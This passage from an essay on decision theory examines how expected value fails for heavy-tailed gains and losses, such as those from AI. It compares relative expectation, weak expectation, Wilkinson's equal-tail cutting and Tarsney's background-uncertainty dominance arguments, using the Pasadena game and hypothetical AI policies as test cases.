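Symmetry does not justify treating the expected difference as zero. Chen and Wang describe a result by Puccetti and colleagues which implies that three payoffs, each with this same Cauchy distribution, can depend on each other so that their average is always 0.22, or, under a different dependence, always −0.22. Neither would be possible if each payoff had a mean of zero.

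The gap between the answers widens when the tails are heavier. Suppose each year brings a 5% chance of a loss from the running example, a 5% chance of a gain with the same distribution, and a 90% chance of neither. An analyst might cap losses at $100 trillion, since people can't lose much more than the world produces, and cap gains at $1,000 trillion, since growth could multiply output. The average loss is then $46 billion and the average gain is $75 billion, so AI appears to be worth $1.5 billion a year. If the caps are swapped, it appears to cost $1.5 billion a year. Raising both original caps tenfold increases the apparent benefit to $2.3 billion a year.

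Using different caps for benefits and harms is legitimate if the analyst knows that the real limits differ. But usually the caps are rough guesses made separately, perhaps by different people, and nobody considers their ratio. An analyst who uses separate caps should therefore try several pairs and report whether the sign of the net benefit changes.

### Whether the value of the future has a mean

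Undefined means are a particular problem for someone who counts all future lives equally, adds up their value and maximises the expected total. Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026) that for such a person every real option may have an undefined expected value, so even saving a child's life would not count as better than doing nothing.

The argument uses a model of the distant future in which life spreads to many settlements, too far apart for one disaster to destroy them all. Each settlement may found new ones or die out, and the average year of life in them is equally likely to be good or bad. The total value then has very heavy tails on both sides. Wilkinson represents it with a simplified distribution called the Aquila game, whose density falls like |v|^(−3/2), so its tail index is ½.

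Strictly, the settlement model has this tail only if settlements start new ones exactly as fast as they die out. If they start new ones at a yearly rate b below the death rate d, one settlement leads to a finite number of settlement-years on average, 1/(d − b). If b is above d, the settlements may last forever, and Wilkinson sets infinite totals aside. But nobody knows the two rates, so anyone who gives d − b a positive probability density just above zero has to average 1/(d − b) over those values. The resulting mean is infinite for the same reason that 1 divided by a uniform random number between 0 and 1 has an infinite mean.

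Wilkinson doesn't claim that the model is right, but giving it any probability above zero makes the overall mean undefined, just as a small doubt about a ceiling on losses made the expected loss infinite. It is hard to be certain that the model deserves no weight at all, even if one argues, for instance, that physics rules out endless expansion.

### What four methods make of the Pasadena game

Philosophers have mostly tested their answers on the Pasadena game, which Nover and Hájek introduced in *Vexing expectations* (2004). It uses the same coin flips as the St. Petersburg game. If the first heads takes n flips, the player receives 2^n/n dollars when n is odd and pays that amount when n is even, so the outcomes are +$2, −$2, +$2.67, −$4, +$6.40 and so on. Multiplying each outcome by its probability and adding the results gives the series 1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + …, whose total depends on the order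 of its terms.

Mark Colyvan suggested in *No expectations* (2006) that dominance reasoning can often be used when expected values fail. One option *stochastically dominates* another if it has at least as good a chance of reaching every amount and a better chance of reaching some amount. Nover and Hájek's Altadena game pays $1 more than the Pasadena game in every case, so it dominates, although neither game has an expected value. The usual axioms of rational choice don't guarantee even this ranking. *Complex Expectations* (Hájek and Nover, 2008) reports a proof by Terrence Fine that those axioms allow any finite values for the two games, including a higher value for the Pasadena game.

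We can't use dominance to decide whether to play the Pasadena game, because playing gives a better chance of winning at least $2, while refusing gives a better chance of not losing money. Most real choices have the same problem, since even a good policy usually has drawbacks.

*Relative expectation*, which Colyvan proposed in 2008, averages the difference between two options across possible states of the world, so it doesn't require either option to have a mean. The Altadena game pays $1 more than the Pasadena game in every state, so the average difference is $1.

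The *overtaking criterion* compares the options quantile by quantile. Economists first used it to compare plans for economic growth whose total utility was infinite, and Chen and Wang adapt it to losses. If F_X⁻¹(p) is the p-quantile of loss X and v(x) measures how bad a loss of x is, then X is better than Y when

∫ [v(F_X⁻¹(p)) − v(F_Y⁻¹(p))] dp < 0, from p = 0 to 1.

If v(x) = x, this is the same as a later version of relative expectation that matches quantiles instead of states. Matching quantiles gives the same number as the state-by-state average whenever that average exists, and it also works in some cases where the average doesn't exist. For example, if X is a Cauchy payoff, the difference between X and −X is 2X, whose average is undefined. But X and −X have the same distribution, so matching quantiles makes them equally good.

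Kenny Easwaran's *weak expectation* is the value that a game's average payoff is increasingly likely to be close to as the number of independent plays grows. According to *Making Do Without Expectations* (Bartha 2016), Easwaran showed that the Pasadena game has a weak expectation of ln 2, or about $0.69. A weak expectation can exist only if x times the chance of a gain or loss larger than x shrinks to zero as x grows. In the Pasadena game, this product is 1/n at the nth payoff, so it shrinks to zero. For the Cauchy distribution, it approaches 2/π, so the average doesn't settle near any value.

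| Comparison | Stochastic dominance | Relative expectation or overtaking with v(x) = x | Weak expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altadena or Pasadena | Altadena | Altadena, by $1 | Altadena, by $1 |
| Pasadena or nothing | no ranking | no ranking | Pasadena, worth $0.69 |
| Cauchy payoff plus $1, or the same payoff without it | plus $1 | plus $1, by $1 | no ranking |
| Cauchy payoff or nothing | no ranking | no ranking | no ranking |

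The Pasadena game's mean is less sensitive to caps on gains and losses than the Cauchy distribution's. Doubling only the cap on gains hardly changes it, because that adds at most about one more winning payoff, and the nth payoff contributes only 1/n. To move the mean from 0.69 to 1.04, the cap on gains has to be roughly the square of the cap on losses. Weak expectations therefore work for the Pasadena game but not for gains and losses with a tail index of 0.8, where the average becomes more scattered as more years are included.

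Philosophers also disagree about whether the game is a fair test. Colyvan called the question of whether to play it ill-posed, but Hájek and Nover argued in *Perplexing expectations* (2006) that it is well posed. *Putting Expectations in Order* (2007) argues that decision theory is right to depend on the order of the terms, so the problem is that it gives too many verdicts rather than none. For AI, one would then need a reason to consider gains and harms in one order rather than another, and I can't think of a good one.

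### Two AI policies

Suppose a government faces the gains and losses described earlier, with a 5% chance of each every year. It is considering two policies.

The first is a response team that costs $20 million a year. It halves the cost of any loss below $10 billion and can do nothing about larger ones. The average saving per loss event is

½ · ∫ x · 0.8x^(−1.8) dx, from 1 to 10, = 2 · (10^0.2 − 1) = $1.17 billion.

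At a 5% chance a year, this comes to $58 million, or $38 million after paying for the team. The extreme gains and losses are the same with and without the team, apart from the fee, so they cancel out of the difference. By relative expectation, the team is therefore worth paying for. Separate caps also cause no problem here, since any caps above $10 billion give practically the same answer.

Stochastic dominance doesn't rank the team above doing nothing, because the government pays the $20 million fee even in the 90% of years with no event. If the team were free, it would dominate doing nothing.

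The second policy is a licensing rule that slows the release of new AI systems. It lowers the yearly chances of a loss event and of a gain event from 5% to 4% each. The avoided losses and the forgone gains both have infinite means, so the expected difference is undefined and relative expectation cannot be used to judge the rule. Capping losses and gains makes the difference finite, but its sign depends on the caps. If the analyst caps losses at $100 trillion and gains at $1,000 trillion, the rule costs about $290 million a year, but if the caps are swapped, it saves about the same amount.

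If the rule lowered only the chance of losses, the expected difference would be plus infinity. Relative expectation would then rank the rule higher even if it cost $1 trillion a year and lowered that chance by a billionth of a percentage point. An expected difference of plus or minus infinity therefore ranks the options but doesn't help decide how much to pay.

According to Wilkinson, relative expectation can show that saving a life today is better than doing nothing, provided that the distant future has the same distribution either way, but it can't evaluate a change in the chance that humanity survives to have that future. *Making Ado Without Expectations* (Colyvan and Hájek, 2016) also concludes that relative expectation doesn't solve all the problem cases.

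Risk aversion can cause problems even in the easy case. Suppose the government uses the overtaking criterion and measures how bad a loss is by its square, v(x) = x². If a loss of x billion dollars exceeds the $10 billion limit, the response team's $20 million fee makes it worse by about 0.04x. The average of this increase over all such losses is infinite, while the benefit of halving smaller losses is finite. The government would therefore reject the team because it makes the largest disasters $20 million more expensive. With v(x) = x^a, this happens whenever a is 1.8 or more.

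### Cutting equal probabilities from both ends

Wilkinson's own proposal, *Invariant Value Theory*, cuts off the best and worst outcomes, each with total probability ε, calculates the mean of the rest, and lets ε shrink to zero. The value of any symmetric distribution is its centre, so the Cauchy distribution and the Aquila game are each worth zero. To compare a wider range of options, Wilkinson applies the same cuts to the difference between the options' quantiles.

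One objection is that the analyst could cut the two ends at different rates. If the analyst cuts a probability of ε from the bottom of the Cauchy distribution and ε/2 from the top, the mean is again (ln 2)/π, because the upper cut is then about twice as far from zero. Wilkinson replies that equal cuts are the only ones that always value a symmetric gamble at its centre. This is a good reason to use equal cuts for someone who already thinks that a symmetric spread of outcomes around v is as good as v for certain. I am less sure of that view because three Cauchy payoffs, each symmetric around zero, can be linked so that their average is always 0.22.

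The theory also violates an axiom called *Independence*. Under Independence, if A is better than B, then a 10% chance of A should be better than a 10% chance of B when the other 90% is the same in both cases. Wilkinson answers that no theory can satisfy Independence here without violating some other very plausible condition.

Under this theory, equal cuts make the licensing rule's avoided losses and forgone gains cancel exactly, so the government should reject the rule if it costs anything. If the chance of a gain event falls to 4.01% instead of 4%, the extremes tilt slightly towards gains, and the rule has infinite value whatever it costs. At 3.99%, its value is minus infinity. No one could estimate these chances to within a hundredth of a percentage point, so the theory's verdict doesn't give the government much guidance.

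Wilkinson acknowledges the implication that if the value of the future is tilted towards the good, any increase in the chance of having that future, however small, is better than any finite benefit to people alive today. Wilkinson suspects that every faithful extension of expected value has this implication.

Someone who finds this unacceptable can give up risk neutrality. Valuing gains and losses by their square roots raises a tail index of 0.8 to 1.6, which gives a finite mean. For the Aquila game, the square root raises the index only from ½ to 1, which isn't enough, but the cube root would work. However, the square root makes people risk-averse about gains and risk-seeking about losses. A government using it would prefer an even chance of losing $100 billion to a certain loss of $40 billion, which is a strange attitude to take towards disasters.

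### How background uncertainty lets dominance rank more options

Stochastic dominance is the least controversial of these methods, but its main weakness is that it leaves many options unranked. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) argues that dominance ranks far more of them once we include our uncertainty about everything else that matters.

Tarsney's basic example is a gamble with an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death. On its own, it neither dominates doing nothing nor is dominated by it. Now suppose that what matters is the total, B plus the result of the gamble, where B is an uncertain background amount that doesn't depend on the gamble. For any level x, the gamble can change whether the total reaches x in two ways:

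- it lifts the total to x or above if it succeeds and B is less than 2 below x, which has probability ½ · P(x − 2 ≤ B < x)
- it drags the total below x if it fails and B is less than 1 above x, which has probability ½ · P(x ≤ B < x + 1).

The first range is twice as wide as the second. The gamble therefore makes the total more likely to reach every level x, unless the density of B changes by more than a factor of two within three units. If B is spread out enough, the gamble dominates doing nothing, and anyone who prefers a higher total should take it, however much they dislike risk.

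This requires a background whose tails fall no faster than exponentially. A normal distribution's tails fall so fast that, far enough out, its density changes by more than any given factor within three units. Tarsney proves that when the tails are heavy enough, an option with a higher expected value than another dominates it if the background is spread widely enough. The proof assumes that there are finitely many possible payoffs, that the background is independent of the choice and its results, and that the total is the sum of the payoff and the background.

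In one illustration, the background has exponential tails and a 95% chance of lying within 500 lives of its centre. An option causes one death with probability ½ and saves two lives with probability p. Its expected value is positive if p is above 0.25, and it dominates doing nothing if p is above about 0.2523, so the dominance test gives almost the same result as expected value.

Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, independently proved a related theorem. If X has a higher mean than Y and both means are finite, some independent noise Z makes X + Z dominate Y + Z. For an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10, the noise can be 99% normal with a standard deviation of $3,500, as long as the remaining 1% has thick enough tails. Pomatto and colleagues point out that people face risks of this size from unemployment and house prices.

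Their theorem doesn't cover the two AI policies, because the government's position has no mean under either. The response team can still come to dominate doing nothing, but a background with exponential tails isn't enough. The team's fee makes every extreme outcome slightly worse, and the background has to offset this at every payoff level. That requires a background with heavier tails than the AI gains and losses, which means a tail index below 0.8.

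Tarsney gives a reason to think some people do have such a background. Someone who cares about the total value in the universe has to consider how large the universe is, and one starting distribution from cosmology gives its volume a tail index of ⅔. If life elsewhere could be good or bad on average, the total is very uncertain in both directions and has no mean. Expected value then can't rank any two options, but dominance can. A finance ministry that counts only national income would have a much narrower and probably lighter-tailed background.

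### What this implies for small chances of vast payoffs

Background uncertainty doesn't make every long shot compulsory. Compare a sure gain of c with a probability p of a prize so large that it lifts the total above any relevant level. The sure gain makes the difference at level x when B is less than c below x. The prize makes the difference whenever B is below x and the prize arrives. The prize therefore dominates only if, for every x,

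p · P(B < x) ≥ P(x − c ≤ B < x).

If B follows a Laplace distribution with scale ρ, which has exponential tails on both sides, the condition becomes p ≥ 1 − e^(−c/ρ), or about c/ρ when c is small compared with ρ. A larger prize doesn't lower this threshold. With ρ = 1,000, dominance requires someone to prefer a 1% chance of an infinite prize to a sure gain of 10, but doesn't require them to prefer it to a sure gain of 11.

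The threshold depends heavily on what the decision-maker counts. Suppose a safety programme costs $1 billion and slightly lowers the probability that everyone in a country dies, a loss valued at $3,400 trillion. Its expected value is positive if it lowers that probability by more than 1 in 3.4 million. If the government counts only money and is uncertain about the rest of the economy on a scale of $1 trillion, dominance requires the programme only if it lowers the probability by at least 1 in 1,000. Between those two figures, dominance allows the government to buy the programme or not.

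Someone who counts the value of all lives everywhere has a much lower threshold. Tarsney considers a billion lives a conservative figure for the scale of that person's uncertainty. The research project from the discussion of probability floors lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion and so saves eight lives on average. The project dominates saving one life for certain if ρ is ten billion lives, but either choice is permissible if ρ is 100 million.

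Tarsney applies stochastic dominance to arguments that reducing extinction risk is overwhelmingly important because the future could contain 10^52 lives, a figure from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If a project raises the chance of such a future by well over one in a billion, dominance alone requires choosing it over saving one life. If it raises the chance by only 10^−30, dominance permits saving the one life instead, even though the project would create 10^22 lives on average. Unlike a fixed probability cutoff, this threshold depends on the alternative, and dividing the vast outcomes into finer categories doesn't change it.

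### Objections to Tarsney's argument

Tarsney uses a story to defend the idea, which many people find odd, that a decision about AI safety should depend on how uncertain we are about distant galaxies. Methuselah, the only being in the universe, can have 100 happy years for certain or a 10% chance of 1,500. Either choice seems reasonable. Then he learns that a box will afterwards add or subtract a random number of years, drawn from a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 10,000. The sure option no longer guarantees 100 happy years, and the gamble now gives a better chance of reaching 100 years, or any other total.

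I find this persuasive as far as it goes, but it has an awkward consequence. If Methuselah could look inside the box before choosing, he would again be free to take the sure 100 years, whatever number he saw. Yet if the box stays closed, he has to gamble, even if he would take the 100 years after seeing any possible number. Wilkinson (2022) raises similar objections in *In defense of fanaticism* to theories on which we should decline tiny chances of enormous value. Such theories can make our rankings depend on remote events, including events in ancient Egypt, and can keep us from ranking options as we already know we would if we learned more.

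Luc Lauwers and Peter Vallentyne object to dominance reasoning itself. Two St. Petersburg games can be linked so that exactly one of them pays its minimum of $2 each time. Half a share in each then pays a total of $3, $5, $9 and so on, with the same probabilities as the usual $2, $4, $8. This combination is the average of the two games, yet it dominates both, which seems impossible. Tarsney replies that gambles with infinite means simply behave this way. The earlier theorems on diversification support that reply, because spreading money over independent infinite-mean gains has the same effect.

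For AI, I think the weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the background is independent of the choice. That assumption is reasonable for a modest programme, such as a response team, which has little effect on distant galaxies or next year's harvest. But a decision about transformative AI could affect the economy, the risk of war and whether people ever settle other planets, which would make all of these part of the gamble rather than the background. The background would then include only what AI couldn't affect, such as places beyond our reach. People who don't care about the value of those places may have too little background uncertainty left for dominance to rank many options.
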